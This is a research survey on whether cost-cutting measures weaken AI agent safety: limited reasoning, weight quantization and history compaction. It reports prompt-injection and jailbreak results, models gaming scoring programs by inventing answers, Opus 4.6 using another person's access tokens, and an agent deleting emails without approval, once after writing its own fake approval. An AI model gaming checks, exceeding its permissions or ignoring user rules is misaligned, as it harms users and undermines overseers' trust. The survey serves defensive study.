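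An attacker may be able to lower a model's reasoning effort. Most reasoning models adjust how much of their allowance they use, and Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made them use less. In this "Think Less" attack, they combined the prompt with 64 examples of the wrong behaviour. It cut o1-mini's reasoning sharply and often made attacks on it more successful, but o1-preview was much more resistant. A developer who sets high effort may therefore not get it during an attack. Monitoring software can flag runs with unusually little reasoning, but most of the other attacks in the study did not shorten the model's reasoning.

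### Open models and visible reasoning

OpenAI sells reasoning models, and outsiders could not check how it had varied the amount of reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using a method called budget forcing. When a model reached its token limit, which ranged from 100 to 16,000, the software ended the reasoning and added "Final Answer:". If the model stopped too early, the software added "Wait," to make it continue.

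The main result held up. In a test of injected instructions, the open model QwQ-32B correctly ignored about 35% of them at the smallest reasoning budget and about 75% at the largest. Its success at protecting a secret key in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80% over the same range. More reasoning made little difference for openly harmful requests, as OpenAI also found. Qwen3-8B refused around 70% of them at every budget.

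This study is more useful than OpenAI's for judging hard limits on reasoning, because budget forcing is such a limit. Two features of the set-up may have increased the gains. The prompt explicitly told the models not to follow instructions in the data, so thinking gave them a chance to apply that rule. A limit of 100 tokens also cuts a model off mid-thought, which is harsher than asking a commercial model for low effort.

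The results reversed when Wu and colleagues counted any forbidden text in the reasoning as a failure, regardless of the final answer. By this measure, the robustness of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model to injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. Its protection of secret keys fell by roughly 60%, and the models' robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

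The main reason is that a longer output has more chances to reveal something forbidden. If each token has a probability of at least *p* of doing so, the probability that it happens at least once in *L* tokens is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per token, that is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to get a password or instructions for making a weapon gains as much from seeing them in the reasoning as in the answer. But an attacker who plants an instruction usually wants the agent to act on it. A model that repeats the instruction while deciding to ignore it may fail this test without doing any harm, so the fall from 90% to 20% is much less alarming than it looks.

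Hiding the reasoning removes most but not all of this risk. Wu and colleagues point to a public contest in which people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Developers who keep an agent's reasoning in logs, or pass it to other agents, may also expose it to more readers than they intend.

Agents add another complication because some models can call tools while still reasoning. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could write tool calls inside their reasoning. As the budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of cases in which Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning avoided an unsafe call fell from 100% to about 87%. This part of the study is the most relevant to agents but also one of the weakest, because the models had no built-in ability to use tools this way and a model with 100 tokens has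 little room to make any call, safe or unsafe.

Comparisons across many models do not settle the question either. Bazinska and colleagues, who built the b3 benchmark, found that reasoning was associated with better security, while Zou and colleagues found little correlation between robustness and the amount of computation a model used to answer.

### Anthropic's tests with thinking on and off

Anthropic publishes more direct evidence, because it runs many of its attack tests twice on the same model, once with thinking on and once with it off. The next table shows the share of individual attack attempts that succeeded without extra safeguards. The results for Opus 4.6 come from its system card, where Anthropic calls the two settings "extended" and "standard" thinking. Those for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 come from the Opus 4.8 system card, where Anthropic also introduced the 129-scenario browser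 test. Anthropic added results for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 in July.

| Model | Coding, on / off | Computer use, on / off | Browser, on / off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0% / 0% | 17.8% / 20.0% | 0.29% / 0.49% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.71% / 45.26% | 12.0% / 14.4% | 50.7% / 47.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 2.34% / 10.43% | 0.46% / 0.39% | 40.0% / 41.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 17.44% | 7.14% / 6.21% | 31.5% / 17.8% |
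| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.29% | 2.25% / 6.04% | 0.93% / 1.01% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% / 0.41% | 0.54% / 0.39% | 3.70% / 4.30% |

Opus 4.6 faced earlier versions of these tests, so its figures cannot be compared with those of the later models, but comparing thinking on and off within each pair is still valid. Attacks succeeded less often with thinking on in ten of the 18 pairs, more often in seven, and equally often in one. Many of the differences are too small to matter, but most of the large ones favour thinking, especially in coding, where switching it off made attacks on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 about four times as likely to succeed.

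The browser result for Opus 4.8 is the clearest exception. VentureBeat reported that with thinking on, attacks succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With thinking off and safeguards on, the rate was 0%. These figures are correct but omit the case with thinking off and no safeguards. Anthropic's full results are as follows:

| Opus 4.8 in the browser | Thinking on | Thinking off |
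|---|---|---|
| No safeguards: successful attempts | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| No safeguards: scenarios with a success | 62.8% | 46.5% |
| With safeguards: successful attempts | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| With safeguards: scenarios with a success | 3.9% | 0.0% |

Switching off thinking made Opus 4.8 harder to attack in the browser, and the gap of 21 scenarios out of 129 is more than chance would easily explain. But the safeguards accounted for most of the protection, and VentureBeat notes that developers who use the model through Anthropic's API do not get them automatically. A developer who switched off thinking because of the reported zero success rate, but did not add the safeguards, would have an agent that fell for 17.8% of these attacks.

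The earlier result of zero successful attacks did not hold in July, when Anthropic tested stronger safeguards and one attack got through with thinking and one without. Whether the agent used thinking therefore hardly mattered in the browser once good safeguards were in place.

Opus 4.8 showed the opposite pattern in coding, where it was safer with thinking on. With 200 attempts per scenario and no safeguards, attackers succeeded at least once in 57.5% of the coding scenarios with thinking on and in 95.0% with it off. With the safeguards of the time, those figures fell to 37.5% and 65.0%. A company that runs Opus 4.8 as both a browser agent and a coding agent should not assume that one reasoning setting is safest for both.

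The effect of thinking can also vary between tests of the same model. Thinking made Opus 4.6 slightly more robust in the browser and computer-use tests. But on a Gray Swan benchmark of attacks through tools, attackers given 100 attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time with thinking on and 14.8% with it off. Anthropic said this differed from earlier Claude models, but could not investigate it fully because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private. Opus 4.8 followed the more familiar pattern on that benchmark, with attackers succeeding 9.6% of the time with thinking on and 14.4% with it off.

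Even the older models were less consistent than Anthropic suggested. In the computer-use test Anthropic published with Opus 4.6, single attempts against Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 41.8% of the time with thinking on and 19.0% with it off.

Turning thinking off made almost no difference for Opus 5 in any of the three tests, so a developer could probably do so without making injection much easier. Sonnet 5 needs more care, because attacks in the computer-use test succeeded nearly three times as often with thinking off. That test has only 14 scenarios, and the number with at least one successful attack rose from four to seven, so a different set of scenarios could give a different ratio. Anthropic notes that its attackers could refine their methods against the test scenarios and try many times, which real attackers usually cannot do.

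### More effort and more cheating

An agent with more time to think can also use that time to find a shortcut. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested this in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. Specification gaming is another name for reward hacking.

In one setting, an agent had to complete several tasks and save its answers in a file. One task was to summarise an article, but the file for that task was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only whether each answer was there and had the right format, and invented a summary of an article that did not exist. In another setting, a customer service agent could improve its ratings by sending the feedback link only to friendly customers.

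The researchers ran six models at low and high reasoning effort, which for the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro meant budgets of 2,480 and 16,000 tokens. All six cheated more overall at high effort, with the largest increases in OpenAI's models. The evidence is weaker for three of the six, because their error bars overlapped. Every model also had at least one setting in which extra effort reduced cheating.

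The two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, did not fit the general trend when the researchers switched reasoning off completely, since their cheating rates were then the highest or tied for the highest. For a developer who wants to limit cheating, a little reasoning may therefore be better than none. However, both models are several generations old. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol fits the trend, since it looked up the official repair far more often at "extra high" effort than at low effort in the coding test described earlier.

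Raising a model's reasoning effort differs from choosing a model trained to reason. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied the effect of training separately by comparing four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards correct answers. The trained version cheated more in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. On average, cheating rose by 43% in settings without coding and by 301% in settings with it. Coding tasks are common in this training, so the models may have learned from them that shortcuts are rewarded. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, since the versions without this training sometimes made too little progress to cheat.

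Training probably also explains the most striking result suggesting that reasoning makes agents less safe. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave agents 375 harmful tasks and 53 simulated tools, including web search and a terminal. Many of the tasks hid a harmful step inside a project that looked legitimate. The standard version of Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese open model, refused 74.4% of the tasks, while its "Thinking" version refused only 27.2%.

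Refusals are an imperfect measure of safety. Ma and colleagues found that some agents seemed safer on complex tasks only because they failed to carry them out. Such failures are unlikely to explain the gap between the two Qwen models, since the standard version did not refuse any of the 60 harmless tasks. But the two versions were trained separately, so the gap does not show what would happen if a developer switched off reasoning in one of them. Ma and colleagues suspect that training for complex planning weakened the earlier safety training.

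The demands of planning may also have distracted the agent from safety. When the researchers told the Thinking version which tool to use at each step, its refusal rate rose from 27.2% to 70.1%. Failure to recognise the harm is a less likely cause, because the models answered yes more than 99% of the time when asked beforehand whether these tasks might be harmful.

The standard version was probably both cheaper and safer here, since it does not write long reasoning before it acts.

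### Why the effect changes direction

The effect of limiting reasoning depends partly on what the model uses it for. Longer reasoning can help a model resist an injection by noticing that an instruction comes from the wrong place, but it can also help the model cheat on a test by noticing a weakness in the scoring. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning gives models that cheat on impulse a chance to reconsider, but helps models that cheat deliberately to do so. The Claude models' high cheating rates without reasoning look more like impulse, and the large increases in OpenAI's models look more like deliberation. The researchers could see little of these models' actual reasoning, so this remains a guess.

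The effect of thinking also depends on where the agent encounters the attack, though nobody has shown why. In a code repository, an instruction to send passwords to a stranger is out of place, and a little thinking may be enough to reject it. Web pages are full of legitimate instructions to click, sign in or fill out a form, so an attacker can disguise a harmful step as one of these. A model that thinks for longer may then be more likely to conclude that the step is part of its task. This could explain why thinking helped Opus 4.8 in coding and hurt it in the browser. It does not explain why thinking made almost no difference for Opus 4.7 in the same browser test, even though the professional attackers had developed their attacks against that model.

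Turning reasoning off can also make an agent take more actions, and each extra action is another chance to read a hostile page or make a mistake. In coding tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna made an average of 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. If each call carried an independent 1% risk of an unsafe action, the chance of at least one during a run would be about 19% with reasoning off and 5% at low effort. The 1% is invented and real risks are not independent, but the example shows how an agent could become less safe without making worse decisions at any single step.

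A cap on the number of steps would limit that exposure directly, but it could also stop the agent halfway through a change or leave it no time to check with the user. Plaut observes that agents often do well by gathering information before they act, which suggests that a developer should not cut steps from the beginning of the task. Neither of the two studies of reasoning budgets tested a cap on steps, so their results offer little guidance on where to set one.

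### Deadlines and targets in the task itself

A token limit can be enforced without the model knowing about it, whereas a deadline or sales target is part of the instructions and gives the agent a reason to break other rules. Lowering the token limit and tightening the deadline may both save money, but their effects on safety need separate tests.

In one setting, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave a sales agent a quota that it could reach only by recording an invalid sale, such as a colleague's sale or a deal with too large a discount. The agent's task was to read its daily emails on the last day of the quarter and record confirmed sales. This setting was among the three with the most cheating on average. More reasoning made the Claude models cheat less here, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more.

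Every run of this scenario combined a performance target with a deadline. Without comparison runs that had no target, nobody can tell how much of the cheating came from the pressure and how much from agents misreading the rules or recording sales carelessly. The pressure was not irresistible, since the cheating rate fell almost to zero when the researchers explicitly told the models not to record invalid sales.

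*PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether agents use tools they should avoid, both with and without pressure. The tools are simulated and meant for dangerous work in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The pressures include short deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, offers of more power and threats to the agent's own survival. On average, the models chose a dangerous tool in roughly a fifth of scenarios without pressure and in nearly half with it. Only the pressures on time, money and resources concern efficiency, but the average includes the others too, so it does not show the effect of a tight deadline alone.

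*ODCV-Bench* (2025) tests agents in 40 scenarios where meeting a measurable performance target conflicts with a rule or an ethical limit. In one version of each scenario, the agent is explicitly told to meet the target, and in the other it only has an incentive to do so. Across 12 models, the share of runs with violations ranged from about 1% to more than 60%. These results concern efficiency only where the target measures speed or cost, and otherwise they are evidence about performance pressure in general. The wide range suggests that a company must test the particular model it plans to use to judge how dangerous a target is.

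Agents sometimes take similar shortcuts when they lack a tool or login they need. Anthropic's staff gave Opus 4.6 a task that required searching the company's knowledge base, but no tool for doing so. The model found an access token for the messaging service Slack on the computer and used its user's account to ask a bot in a public channel. On another occasion, it could not log in to a code-hosting site and used an access token that it knew belonged to someone else. These are isolated incidents, and neither involved a deadline. But they suggest that when developers remove tools to save money, an agent may replace them with tools it has no permission to use. Anthropic found that extra instructions reduced such overeager behaviour in coding but not when the model operated a graphical interface.

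One simple precaution is to tell the agent what to do when it cannot finish. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried this in the three settings with impossible tasks. When they told models in the data-entry setting to skip any task they could not solve, the rate of invented answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. The option to give up worked less well in the two coding settings. Across all three settings, it greatly reduced cheating by OpenAI's and xAI's models but had no effect on the others' cheating or slightly increased it. However, an agent that gives up can look worse on a measure such as cost per completed task than one that makes up an answer.

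## Do numerically compressed models keep their safety training?

Developers who run an open-weight model themselves can also save money by quantizing its weights to fewer bits. In most tests, models refuse harmful requests about as often at 8 bits per weight as at the usual 16. At 4 bits, the results range from no visible change to the loss of most refusals, and the losses tend to grow at 3 bits or fewer. Almost all of this evidence comes from chat, and the few studies of quantized agents mostly measure performance rather than safety.

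### What rounding does to a weight

Four bits can represent only 16 values. Suppose a model contains the five weights below (the numbers are invented). A simple method divides the largest weight by 7 to get a step of 0.10, then stores each weight as a whole number of steps between −7 and 7.

| Original weight | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.70 | −7 | −0.70 | 0 |
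| −0.12 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.31 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

No error exceeds half a step, but one weight is rounded to zero. A single large weight enlarges the step, which can round many more weights to zero. If the group also contained 2.10, the step would grow to 0.30, and the three smallest weights would all become zero.

A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 at 4 bits, not counting memory for the text it is processing. Real savings are a little smaller because the file also stores the step sizes and some parts usually stay at 16 bits. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured a reduction of about 3.4 times instead of 4, which would put the 70-billion-parameter model at roughly 41 gigabytes.

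Popular methods try to reduce the harm caused by rounding. GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error, and AWQ rescales the most important weights so that rounding affects them less. GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, supports versions from about 8 bits down to 2. Some other methods train the model further while compressing it, which introduces additional risks.

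### Why refusals could suffer more than ability

Safety training makes relatively small, targeted changes to a model's weights. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this training may leave a sharp boundary between refusing and complying, which a small disturbance can push the model across. The paper found that even random noise in the weights can substantially weaken safety behaviour.

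Suppose safety training moved the last weight in the table from 0.31 to 0.33. Both values round to 0.30, so quantization erases the change. A move from 0.34 to 0.36 would become a jump from 0.30 to 0.40, five times the intended change. Over many weights these effects roughly balance, but they add noise, which matters most where the model was close to producing a different output. A model that gives the correct capital of France a 99% probability will still name it, but a model that only narrowly refused a cleverly disguised request before quantization may no longer refuse it.

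*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites earlier measurements that fit this account. Under quantization, 5% to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong even when overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. In tests of social bias, uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. On an ability test, newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones, but a model that already refuses 98% of harmful requests has so few left to refuse that new refusals can do little to offset lost ones.

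### When quality holds and refusals fall

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested three models with five compression methods on eight aspects of trustworthiness. Models at 4 bits stayed about as trustworthy as the originals, and moderate quantization sometimes improved scores for ethics and fairness. Trustworthiness fell at 3 bits, where models compressed with GPTQ lost over 50 points in the worst case. Those compressed with AWQ also became riskier at 3 bits, despite scoring well on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

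That last result is a warning against assuming, as developers commonly do, that a compressed model is still safe because it still writes well. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this assumption on six small models: Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion, Mistral 7B and Microsoft's phi-2. The study compared six baselines with 45 compressed versions, of which 34 used GGUF at 2 to 8 bits, five used AWQ at 4 bits and six used GPTQ at 4 bits.

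Each version received 735 prompts that tested quality and general ability, including summaries, questions and code. Another 468 tested refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules), truthfulness and social bias. Kadadekar called a version a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine versions met this definition, and a tenth narrowly missed it on quality. The quality column uses BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer.

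| Model | Compression | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ, 4-bit | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
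| Mistral 7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B (near miss) | GGUF, 2-bit | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Most of these versions would have passed a quality check. The exceptions were the AWQ and GPTQ versions of the smallest Qwen model, which lost both quality and safety. The choice of judge does not explain the pattern. Google's Gemma 3 scored the answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 of them. The two models' labels matched on 89.9% of those answers, and all ten cases still appeared under Claude's labels.

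The number of bits does not explain the lost refusals either. By the judge's count, none of the 22 GGUF versions with 4 or more bits changed its refusal rate by more than 2.7 points, whereas seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions were hidden dangers at 4 bits. The compression method may be responsible, but Kadadekar also ran the three formats in different software. A rise of 8 points in quality after compression is odd. A difference in software or prompt format between the compressed model and its baseline could produce both that rise and some of the lost refusals. The smaller falls in refusal rate are also less certain because the study used only about 100 refusal prompts per version.

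Kadadekar also invokes Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in combined data differs from the trend within each group. Suppose quality and refusals fall together in one model family, while in another refusals fall as quality rises. Pooling the families could then suggest a dependable link that doesn't hold for the second family. In all 36 of the study's pairings of quality and safety measures, the direction of the link differed between models.

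This result is weaker than it sounds. If quality and safety were unrelated, there would be about a 97% chance for any one pairing that the six models would not all show the same direction, so nearly all the pairings would split anyway. The result is therefore consistent with quality being no guide to safety, but it does not establish that the two move in opposite directions in some families. A single model that keeps its quality but loses most of its refusals is enough to refute the shortcut, so the case against it does not depend on the paradox.

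### Milder results, especially in English

Other experiments found much smaller effects. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) compressed three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. In English, three of the six AWQ and GPTQ versions became slightly less safe and three became slightly safer. All six became less safe in both Korean and Arabic. The largest fall was for Llama 3.1 8B in Arabic, where GPTQ cut the share of safe responses from 31.9% to 15.3%.

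Developers often do less safety training in languages other than English, so rounding may more easily undo it in those languages. A company that tests its compressed model only in English could miss the damage, which an attacker could exploit by writing in another language.

At 8 bits, two methods that choose how to round the model's internal signals while it runs were much steadier, with no fall above 3.6 points in any language. But SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method that fixes its settings in advance, broke Gemma 7B so completely that it produced nonsense, which two automatic graders scored as a successful attack every time. A very high attack success rate after compression can therefore mean that the model has stopped working rather than become dangerous.

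### Changes before the model answers

A compressed model might also become more fragile without yet answering differently. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, looked for this in six models with up to 9 billion parameters. Just before a model starts to answer, their method estimates which words it is preparing to use. They counted words related to safety, such as risk or refusal, and words related to compliance, then compared 313 dangerous prompts with 320 harmless ones that sounded alarming.

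The main score is the probability that a random dangerous prompt evokes more safety words than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means the model does not distinguish them. At 8 bits, the score barely changed for any model. At 4 bits, it fell from 0.895 to about 0.854 for Qwen3-1.7B and by less than 0.01 for the ordinary versions of the larger models. Words related to compliance changed more, shifting towards the dangerous prompts by 0.04 to 0.05 on the same scale in all three ordinary Qwen3 models.

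Quantizing the models to 4 bits did not make their answers more harmful. The share of harmful answers fell from 20.4% to 18.8% for Qwen3-1.7B, stayed at 4.8% for Qwen3-4B and fell from 6.7% to 5.4% for Qwen3-8B. All three models refused slightly more often. Prosvirnin and colleagues nevertheless call increased compliance the main vulnerability of quantized models. Their internal measure may be an early sign of weaknesses that stronger attacks would expose, or it may reflect changes that do not matter for safety. Testing the same models with stronger attacks at both precisions would help to settle this.

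One of the six models had been deliberately edited to remove its refusals by changing its weights. When compressed to 4 bits, it recognised danger somewhat better, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 90.4% to 87.5%. The researchers think that rounding partly erased the edit, as it can erase safety training in an ordinary model.

Kadadekar found internal signals no more useful for predicting which versions would fail. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was equally true in versions that stayed safe. Changes in how refusals began were more informative, because models that refused much less often tended to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways. A score based on these changes flagged all ten dangerous versions and left 23 of the 45 unflagged, but Kadadekar tuned the score on the same data.

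### When compression includes more training

Some of the worst reported damage probably comes from retraining rather than rounding. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compressed Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct with four methods, three of which train the model on example conversations. They tried ten harmless examples, ten that subtly taught the model to obey, and ten harmful requests with harmful answers. Llama fulfilled 0.3% of the harmful test requests before compression. The table shows the share it fulfilled at 4 bits.

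| Method | Harmless examples | Examples teaching obedience | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

At 8 bits, where rounding errors are far smaller, the figures with harmless examples were almost as high as at 4 bits: 17.1% for AQLM, 15.1% for LLM-QAT and 41.7% for QLoRA. If rounding were the main cause, doubling the bits should have lowered them much more. Training the 16-bit model on the same examples would separate the effect of rounding from the effect of training. Data used to compress a model needs the same scrutiny as any other training data.

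AWQ does no such training. Chen and colleagues tested it with an attack that changes how randomly the model picks its words. The attack succeeded on the original Llama 18.2% to 29.8% of the time, depending on the setting. Compression to 4 bits raised that rate by 4.5 to 17.3 points, to a maximum of 42.4%. The attack itself accounts for part of that maximum, so the increase over the 0.3% for plain requests is not all due to quantization. The AWQ version fulfilled 10.5% of plain requests at 8 bits, 17.4% at 4, 29.5% at 3 and 38.6% at 2.

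### Repairing the damage

The repair method, also called Q-resafe, gives the same prompts to the original and compressed models. It trains the compressed model to prefer the original's answers to its own, changing only the weights that seem most important for safety. With harmless examples, the repair lowered the 4-bit Llama model's attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.8% and took 1.2 hours on a graphics processor. The model's conversation-quality score rose from 6.4 to 7.1 out of 10.

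That repair updated 60% of the weights. Updating only 20% took half an hour but left the rate at 13.9%. Selecting which weights to update saves time but doesn't make the model safer than ordinary training on the same preferences, which took 3.8 to 9.6 hours and gave equal or slightly better safety. After compression with harmful examples, the repair still left Llama's rate more than 13 points above the original model's.

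Another approach keeps the most important weights at 16 bits and compresses the rest. Al Hakim and colleagues protected 60% of the weights this way and restored or improved safety on most tests. But this results in an average of 11.2 bits per weight, so the 70-billion-parameter model would need about 98 gigabytes instead of 35. Protecting 20% would need about 56 gigabytes. In a smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B, protecting 20% still kept the rate of harmful answers below the original model's.

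Some of the gains are hard to explain as repair of the damage from compression. In Korean, 15.2% of Llama's answers were safe before compression, 9.6% after compression with AWQ, and 66.1% with protected weights, even though the protected model differs from the original only in its rounding errors.

Developers can also make a model's safety training more robust before anyone compresses the model. After normal safety training, Liu and colleagues repeatedly shift the weights in random directions, measure how much safety suffers, and adjust the weights to reduce that loss. They report that a few such steps improve robustness with modest extra computation. This would suit a company that releases open weights and cannot control how its users compress them.

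### From chat to agents

None of the safety tests above gave a model tools. They mostly measured whether the model refused harmful requests, while an agent typically fails by overwriting a colleague's file or obeying an instruction hidden in an email. A compressed model could keep its refusals but become worse at noticing these risks, or it could lose refusals it never needs in its everyday work. The tests also used small models, so they provide little evidence about the large ones that many companies run as agents.

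Most research on quantized agents concerns ability. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, tested 15 models on 12 tasks and found that 4-bit quantization lowered performance by 1% to 3% on planning workflows and using tools, but by 10% to 15% on realistic applications. Compounding errors could explain the difference, since a 2% loss at each of six dependent steps becomes a total loss of about 11%. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) makes the related criticism that scores averaged over tasks do not show how compression affects an agent whose steps each depend on the one before.

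Mehboob and colleagues recorded those steps on 115 programming problems, which four models attempted three times each at 16 and 4 bits. They found no statistically significant loss of accuracy at 4 bits, but some agents worked very differently. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 17 problems without running its code and 10 after testing it at 16 bits, compared with 0 and 25 with AWQ. Mistral's coding model Devstral tried to use its tool less often, on 21.4% of problems with GPTQ instead of 42.0%. More tool calls reduce the savings from compression and expose an agent to more outside content, while fewer tests mean that it hands over unchecked work.

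Such changes are sometimes large enough for an outsider to detect. *AgentProv* (2026) uses a model's tool choices to check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. It could not distinguish two 8-bit models from their originals. At 4 bits, it accepted Qwen2.5-7B but rejected Llama 3.1 8B, which means the Llama model's tool choices had changed, though not necessarily for the worse.

In the closest test of safety, Kennedy and Kennedy (2026, *Fidelity Is Not Safety*) gave models a written procedure of about ten steps and a second one as a distraction, then asked for the exact steps to follow. An agent that invents a step might take an unauthorised action, though here the models only listed the steps. Moderately quantized models passed the test, but heavier quantization added about one invented step per ten queries.

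A different kind of compression, which replaces large tables of weights with simpler approximations, had the worst results. It made Mistral 7B invent 1.7 extra steps per query but reduced its ability to predict ordinary text by only 7%, well within the usual limit for approving a compressed model.

There is even less evidence on how compression affects resistance to hidden instructions. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports that injected text succeeded 47.0% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B and 42.5% against a 4-bit version of the 14-billion-parameter model. The study used 4 bits only to fit the larger model onto one graphics card and did not test that model at 16 bits, so the effect of compression cannot be separated from that of size. A simple experiment to isolate the effect of compression would run the same agent against the same attacks at both precisions and count its unsafe actions.

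## What happens to safety rules when an agent's history is shortened?

Developers can also save money by shortening the history that an agent rereads at every step. The shortened history often leaves out rules that the user set earlier, and agents then break them. Storing the rules outside the shortened history prevents most of these violations and costs very little.

### How an agent shortens its history

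A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent on a long task eventually fills it. Well before then, the developer is paying to process a long history on every call, and models reason less well over very long inputs. Context compaction, which shortens the history, eases all three problems.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shortens its history. When the history reaches a set threshold, the harness sends all of it to the model and asks for a summary. The summary replaces the history, and the agent continues from it. The next compaction condenses that summary and everything that has happened since. Most other popular agents work similarly, though some first try steps that take less compute, such as clearing old tool results.

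In the inbox example from the first section, replacing the first twenty emails with a 1,000-token summary would cut about 180,000 of the 530,000 tokens the model reads. At the prices used there, that saves about 5 cents, but making the summary costs about 2 cents. The harness usually keeps the full record on disk, but rereading it at every step would be expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing 800,000 tokens into 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes.

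Whether a safety rule survives depends partly on the prompt the harness uses to summarize the history. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 of these compaction prompts from widely used agents and found that most request decisions and next steps. An instruction not to delete anything without approval is neither a decision nor a next step, so a summary can describe the work accurately and still omit the instruction.

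### The inbox experiment

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that the agent OpenClaw had started deleting her emails even though she had told it to confirm before acting. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and a mailbox of 460 emails.

The simulated user asked the agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, but not to act until told to. The agent had a tool for deleting emails, and nothing outside the model prevented it from using it. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it with OpenClaw's prompt. The user then sent a message such as "Keep going" and never approved a deletion.

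The agent deleted emails in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 afterwards. The rule was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30. In one session, the request for suggestions had also become a task to delete promotional and spam emails. When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions.

OpenClaw's prompt has a section for the user's constraints and preferences, but the rule remained in only 25 of 100 sessions. The agent broke it in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where it was missing (37%). Losing the rule therefore made a violation much more likely, though the agent still deleted nothing in most of the sessions without it.

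The researchers made only 20 summaries and continued from each with five different phrases, so the sample is smaller than it looks. The agent was also further into the task after compaction, when deleting emails was the obvious next step, and no comparison group continued with the full history. Restating the rule while keeping the summary and mailbox the same more than halved the number of sessions with deletions, which is better evidence of cause.

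Even with the rule restated, the agent still failed 13 times. In one case, it wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

### How many rules survive

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 rules, such as never including the user's name in a reply. They added each rule to the start of long histories of chat, tool use and online research, then checked whether the summary of each history still included it. On average, only 17% of the rules remained.

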